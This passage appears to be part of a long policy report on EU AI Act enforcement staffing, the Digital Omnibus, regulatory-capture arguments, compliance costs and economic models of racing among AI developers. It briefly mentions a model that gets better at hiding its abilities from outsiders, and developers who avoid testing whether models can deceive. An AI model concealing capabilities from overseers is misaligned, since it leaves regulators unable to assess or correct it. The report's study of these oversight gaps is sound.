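A year later the office had grown but still had far fewer staff than the drafters had asked for. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, got the figures from a Commission official at the end of July. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower number for the unit that evaluates models. In September, eight think tanks and dozens of experts were asking for more staff, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) on the Czech site AI Founders.

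| | Requested | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety team | 100 (drafters, 2025) | 38 |
| Everyone implementing the AI Act | 200 (drafters, 2025) | 145 in the whole AI Office, some of whom do other work |
| Enforcement team | 160 by 2030 (think tanks, 2026) | 36 |

The safety team has 38 people, so if 200 models counted as systemic risks, each person would have about five to watch. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people. Money is one obstacle, but the drafters thought the Commission also had to change how it recruits. They pointed to the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches specialists directly, hires quickly and pays them far more than a normal government salary.

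The AI Office also has more ordinary rules to enforce. Since 2 August, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can detect. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office is responsible for these rules, and for the Act's bans, wherever one company supplies both the model and the system built on it, and on very large online platforms. The companies that make the most dangerous models also run some of the most popular chatbots, so the office has to check both their labels and their safeguards.

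Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should focus its staff on the few developers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with risks such as hacking, but warned against ignoring biological weapons and loss of control just because they had produced no visible "warning shot". In July, *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office was expected to begin with widespread priority issues such as safety and security.

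Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. At METR's pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. A company can now be fined just for refusing a request for information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler infers from the first requests that the office expects developers to have already classified their models, prepared their documents and appointed a representative in the EU. Much of that is ordinary compliance, apart from the extra questions on systemic risk.

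New channels could help the office hear of dangers that companies keep quiet about.

- Insiders, including employees, contractors and shareholders, can use a whistleblower tool that has existed since November 2025, as Pingen (2026) describes in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer, under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).
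- Anyone can complain about an AI system that the office supervises.

Only the whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The drafters had asked for such a channel, and the Commission opened it within five months. But legal protection against retaliation did not begin until August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, so insiders had to rely on secrecy for about eight months.

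Complaints may also lead the office to focus on frequent harms. AI Founders predicts that with so few staff, enforcement will depend mainly on who complains. People notice a missing label or a manipulative chatbot, but if a model gets better at hiding its abilities, that may go unnoticed outside the company. Whistleblowers can report such changes, and their reports should go to the safety team first.

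The office has also appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts first met shortly before enforcement began. They bring some of the outside knowledge that the drafters found lacking. But Abate's job covers innovation and adoption as well as testing, and the panel is not a full-time foresight unit. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026).

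### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 mostly delayed rules on ordinary harms. High-risk duties now start in December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) also describes a new ban, from 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Omnibus did not delay the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

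Lawmakers postponed part of the Act to ease the burden on companies and authorities, but the part about catastrophic risk went ahead. This is evidence against the idea that lawmakers who want manageable rules always neglect rare dangers. Many national authorities were not ready in any case. Gao cites a European Parliament briefing showing that only eight member states had named their single contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

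The delay will also allow a rough test of whether the high-risk duties take scarce specialists away from work on catastrophic risks. If they do, that work should decline around December 2027 at developers that sell high-risk systems, but not at similar developers without such products. Researchers would need to start recording staff and testing hours before then.

Postponement makes the rules less predictable. A company that prepared for the original date of August 2026 spent money earlier than it had to, while a rival that waited lost nothing. If companies come to expect such delays, fewer will prepare for the next deadline.

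The new ban shows that lawmakers can act quickly when a harm is obvious. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok appeared there, and the ban on such tools applied less than a year later. Lawmakers seldom get a comparable prompt to act on rare catastrophes until it is too late.

### Stable duties and changing details

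There is a good argument for changing the rules as little as possible. A few dozen officials can enforce only a short list of duties, and every revision gives companies new wording to dispute, makes results harder to compare from year to year, and reopens negotiations. Japan's power companies bargained over each proposed safety rule through their trade association, and when regulators began moving towards binding rules on severe accidents in 2010, the companies lobbied to slow them down. Safety advocates who ask for frequent reviews of the EU Code might find that each review weakens the Code.

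But a duty can stay the same while its details change. Japan could have required every reactor to survive a total loss of power for a set time, and kept that rule unchanged for decades while estimates of the highest wave rose. The Code can keep its duty to test for dangerous abilities while the tests improve. It already requires methods that are at least state of the art in most cases, and developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think them inadequate.

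This leaves much of the updating to the companies, as Japan did with its nuclear plant operators. In 1991, an official panel said that operators should plan for severe accidents using their own expertise, without detailed regulation. The National Diet of Japan's inquiry found that the emergency equipment they chose was less robust than the equipment for normal operation. The AI Office is in a better position than the one NISA created for itself, since it receives developers' frameworks and can fine the developers, but it needs staff who can tell when a framework is out of date. A short list of duties makes that easier only if the office uses the time it saves to look for new dangers.

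Regulators have several ways to change the details, and they differ in speed and legal force.

| Method | How fast | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Several months or more | Change binding details, such as the 10^25 threshold | Covers only what the Act lets the Commission change |
| Guidance | Potentially weeks | Explain how to meet existing duties | Does not bind companies |
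| Emergency update to the Code | At once, when the text is ready | Deal with a sudden danger | Binds nobody who refuses to sign |
| Expiry date | Known in advance | Force a decision on whether to keep a rule | A useful rule may lapse |

A delegated act lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without a full new law. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and either can extend that to six. The period ends early only if both say they have no objection. Otherwise, at the pace METR reports, this step alone takes between 0.8 and 1.7 doublings. That is fast enough for a threshold that needs moving every year or two, but too slow for a method of attack that spreads in days.

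Guidance from the AI Office suits new testing methods because the office can correct it quickly if it turns out to be wrong. Developers don't have to follow it, but those who don't would have to defend their own approach to the office. An emergency update is even faster, so it is more likely to contain a mistake, which every signatory would then copy. The Commission could limit the damage by making each emergency update expire after six months unless a proper review confirmed it.

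Expiry dates are riskier on safety duties meant to be permanent, because companies that opposed a duty could end it by delaying its renewal instead of winning a vote to repeal it. Expiry dates do less harm on exemptions, such as the Code's exemption from outside testing for similarly safe models. If that exemption ended every year unless the AI Office renewed it, a missed renewal would mean more testing for developers, so they would have a strong reason to submit new evidence on time.

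## Whether compliance costs protect established AI companies

Every new safety duty gives developers more work, and a company with thousands of employees can handle that work more easily than one with twenty. Accelerationists suspect that this is why some large AI companies support safety laws. They think the laws keep out competitors more than they prevent catastrophes.

### Baptists and bootleggers

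In the best-known version of the argument, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) compares supporters of AI rules to two groups from when the United States banned alcohol. The Baptists sincerely believed that drink was ruining society. The bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally because legal sales had stopped. In AI, he says, the Baptists are the people who truly fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if rules shut out start-ups and open-source developers.

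Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking reform after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks took over the reform and have since grown much larger. Fortune (2023) quotes his prediction for AI, made on a podcast, that big companies want a barrier that forces everyone in the business to have "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people".

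Banking is weaker evidence that compliance costs protect large companies than it seems. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, grew from about $2.2 trillion in assets at the end of 2008 to about $3.7 trillion at the end of 2022, but the US economy grew by a similar proportion. New banks did become rare. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) counted seven between 2009 and 2013, compared with more than 100 a year from 1990 to 2008. It estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because of low interest rates and weak demand for banking. Regulation may have kept some banks out, but by this estimate it was not the main cause.

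Andreessen also rejects the danger itself, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error". A safety advocate could still accept his argument about capture, because it doesn't depend on this claim. He accepts that the Baptists may be right and still end up serving the bootleggers. His firm, a16z, invests in start-ups that stand to gain from lighter rules. *Why AI Will Save the World* ends by arguing that big AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, as long as they can't get the government to protect them as a cartel.

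### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had told a conference in Berkeley that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) urged the public to force AI companies to disclose more, including economic data and details of AI systems that don't behave as their developers intended.

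Clark found this "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said simple rules could benefit the whole industry if they had thresholds to protect start-ups, and compared disclosure to labels on food and medicine. He hoped openness now would prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one he thinks held back nuclear power.

Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic had supported the bill and had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers. He had earlier told KQED that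 the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 hurts start-ups, but it doesn't fully answer Sacks's complaint about state laws in general. A well-known company's support for one careful bill may make it easier for legislators elsewhere to pass careless ones. To show that this happened, Sacks would need evidence that Anthropic's support changed votes on those other bills.

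*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the two sides argued again in August 2026. An investor, Gavin Baker, said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, which Anthropic called "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei wrote that whether regulation helps or hurts competition depends on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks, who had left the White House job by then, replied that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval, and that China would not impose the same delays on itself.

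Kahn sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, although chains probably find the rules easier to follow. But a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier AI company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many AI developers would survive. Sacks's queue for approval is a separate problem from the cost of compliance. A start-up with one product has nothing to sell while it waits, and a leading company loses some of its lead. The EU Code avoids this problem because it doesn't require approval before a release.

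By September, some people who want AI regulated were also worried about regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticised President Trump for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, similarly warned that rules backed by the two companies could create an oligopoly. His warning is more credible because he has invested in Anthropic and would presumably profit from such an oligopoly.

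### How rules can favour large firms

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its standard form in 1971. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule that limits competition may cost each customer only a few euros a year but earn each protected company millions, so only the companies hire lobbyists.

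The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, adds that this can happen even when companies aren't cynical. They may share the campaigners' fears, or support a moderate rule to head off a harsher one. Legislators also rely on companies to explain the technology, which lets the companies shape legal definitions. Entrepreneurs who have not yet started a business have no one to represent them.

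The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). The Board decided who could fly each route and what they could charge, so it could turn newcomers away. From 1958, a separate agency made the safety rules. The case is a good reason not to let an AI agency choose which companies may enter the market, but it is much weaker evidence against safety duties that any company can meet.

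Rules that nobody lobbied for can also favour large firms, because some compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are the same for a firm of any size. Suppose a safety duty costs every developer €10 million a year, and each would otherwise make a profit of 20% of its revenue.

| Yearly revenue | Duty as a share of revenue | Profit before the duty | Profit after the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 50% | €4 million | Loss of €6 million |
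| €200 million | 5% | €40 million | €30 million |
| €1 billion | 1% | €200 million | €190 million |
| €50 billion | 0.02% | €10 billion | €9.99 billion |

The smallest firm has to find patient investors, sell itself or close. A larger firm could profit from the rule if it gains enough of the smaller firms' customers. At a 20% margin, it needs €50 million in new sales to recover its €10 million compliance cost, roughly what it would gain if three firms of the smallest size closed and all their customers switched to it. For the largest firm in the table, €50 million is 0.1% of revenue, so a small increase in sales would cover the cost.

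This arithmetic makes Andreessen's suspicion reasonable, but the suspicion fits Anthropic less well. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in yearly revenue by August 2026. A €10 million duty would barely affect Anthropic or its closest competitors, which include OpenAI and Google. With an exemption for firms below €500 million in revenue, the small firm would pay nothing and no firm would pay more than 2% of its revenue.

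The R Street Institute argues that public regulation crowds out private alternatives, such as industry standards and insurers' conditions. It expects private rule-makers to do a good job because they would lose customers if their assurances proved worthless. Dickinson would rely mostly on existing general laws, such as the right to sue for damage. Both approaches suit frequent failures, because customers and courts see the results, but they are poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A worthless assurance might go unexposed for decades, and a court can't collect more in damages than the developer and its insurer own.

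### What happened under the GDPR

The best evidence on how a technology law affects competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from Google to a student with a mobile game. Small firms are exempt from some record-keeping but little else.

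Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many apps have hardly any users, so the departures may not have mattered much, but the drop in new apps matters more because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the economists estimated that GDPR would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

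Those effects are large, but the store serves the whole world, so there was no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also tightening its own requirements for apps in 2018, which may account for some of the departures. The estimate of consumers' losses leaves out any privacy they gained.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration among vendors rose by 17%, measured by the sum of their squared market shares. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most relative to others.

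By the end of 2018, the overall effect had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites over 18 months and also found that Google lost less than its competitors and gained market share in advertising and visitor statistics.

In the vendor studies, small vendors lost business because websites dropped them, whether or not they could afford to comply. Andreessen's argument leaves out this mechanism. A website owner who is nervous about a new law may keep Google and drop a less familiar firm. Similarly, a hospital choosing an AI model might prefer a developer that has signed the EU Code because the hospital expects less legal trouble. An exempt start-up would save the cost of complying but have no evidence of compliance to show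 the hospital, so a cheap way to comply voluntarily might help it more than the exemption does.

The GDPR is a poor guide to how much compliance costs protect established companies at the frontier, because it reached millions of organisations, whereas the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected the chapter to cover between 5 and 15 developers. The AI Act's high-risk rules are closer to the GDPR. Renda and colleagues, in a 2021 study for the European Commission, estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. For a start-up with €2 million in annual revenue, the set-up would cost about 10% to 17% of that revenue.

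Rules about particular uses of AI can apply even more broadly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a since-abandoned Texas bill on discrimination by AI systems. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who used a chatbot to draft a job description might have had to write an impact assessment. The fixed-cost argument is therefore stronger against rules on common harms, which apply to many ordinary businesses, than against rules on catastrophes, which apply to a few very rich ones.

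### What the Code's safety duties might cost

Public estimates of the cost of frontier safety rules are rough. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes an estimate of 1–2% of costs, which would be $10 million to $20 million for a developer that spends $1 billion a year. The effect on competition depends on whether compliance costs rise with a developer's spending. If they rise in proportion, small firms are no worse off relative to large ones. If they are fixed at $10 million, a developer that spends $50 million a year would need 20% of its budget for compliance.

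The cost of the Code's required testing looks mostly fixed. Suppose ten testers spend the suggested 20 business days on each of the four risks that must be tested, and each tester costs €2,000 a day. Testing one model then costs €1.6 million, whether the model cost €15 million or €3 billion to train. Protecting the model against skilled hackers could cost far more, though a company with a valuable model would pay for some of that protection even without the Code. A small firm may also find staffing a bigger problem than money if only two or three of its employees can do the tests.

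Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that producing a frontier AI system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten US firms do it. Complying with the Code costs little by comparison, and the price of computing power keeps out far more start-ups than the law does.

The trouble is that the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is no longer near the frontier. Suppose a chip manages 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the threshold takes:

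10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours

That training run costs about $14 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. A duty that costs $10 million to meet would add about 70% to that, but only 1% to the cost of a $1 billion run. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, as the Code's drafters asked, the safety chapter will increasingly apply to firms that can't easily afford to comply. The Code lets small firms give less detail in their Model Reports, but they still have to assess all four risks, and the tests probably cost more than writing the reports.

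Fines can also burden small firms more than large ones. Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 million in sales, the maximum is 75% of its yearly sales. The European Commission has to keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to demand that much, but the possibility could still frighten investors.

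### Large developers that oppose the rules

Most large developers should want safety laws if those laws mainly protect them, but in 2025 most did not. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, as The Decoder reports, and OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it". That August, OpenAI's head of global affairs had written to California's governor to oppose rules that might drive start-ups out of the state, although the letter did not name the bill. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the advice OpenAI and Google gave the US government on AI policy in March 2025. OpenAI warned that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy decisions. In Europe, Meta and Google both criticised the Code.

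Capture theory can also explain why a large company would oppose a rule, since the company may gain more from having no rule than from one that burdens its rivals. But if the theory fits both support and opposition, a company's position on a bill is poor evidence of whether the bill protects incumbents. Looking at who has to pay and who is exempt is more useful.

Large developers' positions have also changed. Karpf reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably in September 2026 when Amodei called for slower development and industry regulation. The break-ins that summer may have persuaded them that the danger was real. They may also have seen that slower development would benefit companies that are already ahead.

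### Small firms with dangerous models

Exemptions protect competition, but they are based on the assumption that small firms make less dangerous models. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company with about 20 employees and no product, at $32 billion. A company like that could buy enough computing power to match the leading developers and still have revenue below the limit for almost any exemption.

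A firm can also do it cheaply by following the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking. If that gap holds and a leading developer finds that its new model can carry out a major cyberattack alone, other people may be able to download a model with the same ability about half a year later. They could remove its safeguards, and the company that released it could not take it back.

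An exemption for small firms is therefore risky, but the delay gives regulators some warning because tests at the largest developers show which abilities are coming. A regulator could then require smaller developers to test for one danger instead of completing the whole procedure. In the earlier example, testing for a single risk costs €400,000, or 2% of a firm's €20 million revenue. A government institute could also run the test at public expense, which would spare smaller developers most of the fixed cost.

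Neither step would deal with developers abroad, such as the Chinese companies behind many of the best downloadable models. The AI Act applies to models they place on the EU market, and it does not exempt open-source models with systemic risk from its safety duties. But it is hard to keep these models out of Europe when people can copy the files from anywhere.

### Regulating companies instead of models

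Ball and Ramakrishnan propose instead that rules cover any company that spent more than, for illustration, $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, so the idea has had at least one supporter in the same administration as Sacks.

They begin with the weaknesses of computing thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by spending more computation on each question, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly took less computation to train than the threshold of 10^26 operations that California legislators had proposed that year. It is also hard to say what counts as training. A developer might use one model to write practice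 material for another, or restart a failed run, and states could count the extra computation differently. Companies would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a rule that instead applied directly to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A company that never tested whether its model could deceive people would stay outside the law. This would be worse than ordinary crowding out, because developers would deliberately avoid looking for rare dangers. A trigger based on spending doesn't depend on what the company finds.

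Rules for whole companies can also cover dangers that no single model creates. Thieves might steal a new training method, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. A developer might also have one model that is a skilled agent but lacks information about dangerous biology, and a weaker model that has the information but can't act on it. Each might pass its own tests even though the two are dangerous together.

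Because the trigger is based on research spending, it keeps fixed compliance costs from burdening small companies. A company that spends $1 billion or more on research would pay at most 1% of that to meet a duty that costs $10 million, and start-ups would pay nothing. But the trigger ignores what a company's models can do, so it can miss a small developer whose models are dangerous. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 used about $5.6 million of computing power. Its total research budget was larger, but a company that learns from published methods can spend much less than the one that invented them.

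| The rule applies to | Large developer | Rich start-up with no sales | Small firm that catches up cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered once it spends enough | Exempt |
| Models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered only if its training is above the threshold |

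Ball and Ramakrishnan don't want company-based rules to replace all others, and they mention mixed designs, such as a law that puts a whole company under supervision if it has one powerful model. A regulator could also apply the full set of duties to the biggest spenders and a few narrow tests to everyone else above a computing threshold.

A company-based trigger could also save much of supervisors' time, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider scarce. If the AI Office supervised ten companies instead of 200 models, it would have nearly four safety staff for each company instead of one for every five models. Some staff would still have to watch developers below the threshold, since a small firm's dangerous model might otherwise go unnoticed until its release.

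## Whether protected companies take fewer catastrophic risks

Rules that protect large AI developers from competition could still make a catastrophe less likely. A company that expects good profits for decades has a lot to lose from a disaster, while a company close to failure may gamble. Economists have studied this mainly in banking, where they call the value of a bank's expected future profits its charter value, after the charter, or licence, that a bank needs to operate.

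### What a company stands to lose

Suppose a developer is thinking of releasing a model before it has finished testing. The early release would bring in extra profit g, but it carries a chance p of a disaster that ruins the company and wipes out future profits worth V. If the company cares only about its own money, it declines the gamble when:

g < p × V

If g is €10 million and p is 5%, the company will turn down the risk only if V exceeds €200 million. The highest chance of ruin it will accept is g divided by V.

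| What the company counts as its loss | Highest chance of ruin it accepts for €10 million |
|---|---|
| €100 million of future profits | 10% |
| €200 million of future profits | 5% |
| €400 million of future profits | 2.5% |
| €400 million of future profits and €10 billion of harm to other people | 0.1% |

The last row is hypothetical, because the company counts harm to outsiders only if it expects to pay for it. A rule that raised the company's future profits from €200 million to €400 million would halve the risk it was willing to take, but that risk would still be about 25 times what it would accept if it counted everyone's losses.

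Competition can also make waiting costly. If a company would lose €5 million of business to a rival by delaying its release, it declines the gamble only if V exceeds €300 million. Protection from rivals removes that cost. But a protected company may also have more customers for a risky product, and if g doubles along with V, the company takes the same risks as before.

### Evidence from banking

US banks used to pay a flat premium for deposit insurance, so a reckless bank paid no more than a careful one, and insured depositors had little reason to care which they used. Yet the system worked well for most of its first 50 years and ran into major trouble only in the early 1980s. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested one explanation, that growing competition had reduced banks' charter values, leaving them with less to lose, so they bought riskier assets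 and held less capital. The data, described in Keeley's 1988 working paper of the same title, cover 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

Bad management could also explain this pattern, since a badly run bank is likely to have both poor prospects and risky loans, however little competition it faces.

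Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used 19th-century bank rules to isolate the effect of competition on banks' behaviour. Founders needed twice as much capital to open a national bank if the town had more than 6,000 people at the last census. The 1880 census put some towns above that line, making them harder for new banks to enter than very similar towns that stayed below it. Existing banks didn't have to raise more capital, so any difference in their behaviour came from the threat of new competitors. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019), an earlier summary of the research, reports that lending grew about 20 percentage points less over ten years in towns with higher barriers. Banks in towns that were easier to enter took more risk and were more likely to fail in hard times.

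A similar rule would make a good experiment for AI, because this one protected incumbent banks without changing what they had to do. There was no deposit insurance or central bank at the time, so the banks were probably not counting on a government rescue. But each bank had a single branch serving one town, and their failures were very different from a catastrophe that harms millions of people who never dealt with the company. Protection also had a drawback, since the extra lending in more competitive towns came with faster economic growth.

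Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, argued that protection can make banks riskier. A bank with few competitors can charge more for loans, and expensive loans can push borrowers into riskier projects. Suppose a business borrows €100 and can choose between a safe project that returns €112 and a risky one that has a 40% chance of returning €120 and otherwise returns nothing, leaving the business bankrupt and the loan unpaid. At 5% interest, the safe project leaves the business €7 and the risky one leaves it €6 on average, so it chooses the safe one. At 10%, the figures are €2 and €4, so it chooses the risky one, and the bank now has a 60% chance of losing its money. An AI developer with little competition could cause a similar problem if it raised its prices and customers switched to cheaper models with weaker safeguards.

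Boyd and de Nicoló described the existing evidence as "mixed", and later evidence was mixed too. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection overall between competition and stability. The results depended partly on how researchers defined each. An average near zero can hide strong effects in opposite directions, so this doesn't overturn the finding from the 1880s, but it is a good reason not to assume that protecting AI companies would make them careful.

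### Racing to be first

AI developers may care more about what they could gain by being first than about the charter value they could lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

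A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams end up choosing the same safety level:

μ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. More teams mean less safety, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to worry about the risk of its own AI. A larger μ means more safety, because a team gains little by cutting corners when skill decides the race. Armstrong and colleagues have other formulas for teams that know more. With μ at 2, the chances of disaster are:

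| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

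In the model, having fewer competitors usually lowers the risk, but extra teams can also lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is seldom weak.

The model omits courts and regulators. It also assumes that safety's only drawback for a team is falling behind in the race, that each team chooses only once, and that only the first AI can cause a disaster. The assumption that a team considers losing as bad as a disaster is extreme for a company whose owners and staff could be among the victims. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could differ between teams and that a more realistic race would unfold over time.

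Information can have the opposite effect when companies can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge advances steadily. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. If the danger is low, both firms race, and if it is high enough, they can hold back out of self-interest. At levels in between, they may race or hold back.

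Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its progress for six months, the firm can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same economists, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. A rule requiring developers to disclose their internal progress is therefore more likely to help if they can still slow down after learning that a rival has slowed down.

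*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares having fewer developers with making all of them slow down. It models the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. In the model, each developer gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe in Gan's model |
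|---|---|
| Two, racing | 53% |
| Three, racing | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 81% |
| Three, but one slows down alone | 57% |
| Three, under a common limit on research | 6% |

Removing one of three developers cuts the risk by 22 percentage points, while limiting all three to a slower pace cuts it by 69 points. Under this common limit, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. Gan chose the limit that maximizes the developers' combined profits, so slowing down would be in their own interests if they could all be sure of doing it together.

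The figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three developers would race at the assumed speed. If their risk were 25% instead, the common limit would reduce it to about 4%. Gan also assumed that, at a given pace of work, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, developers sometimes race less hard as their number grows, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

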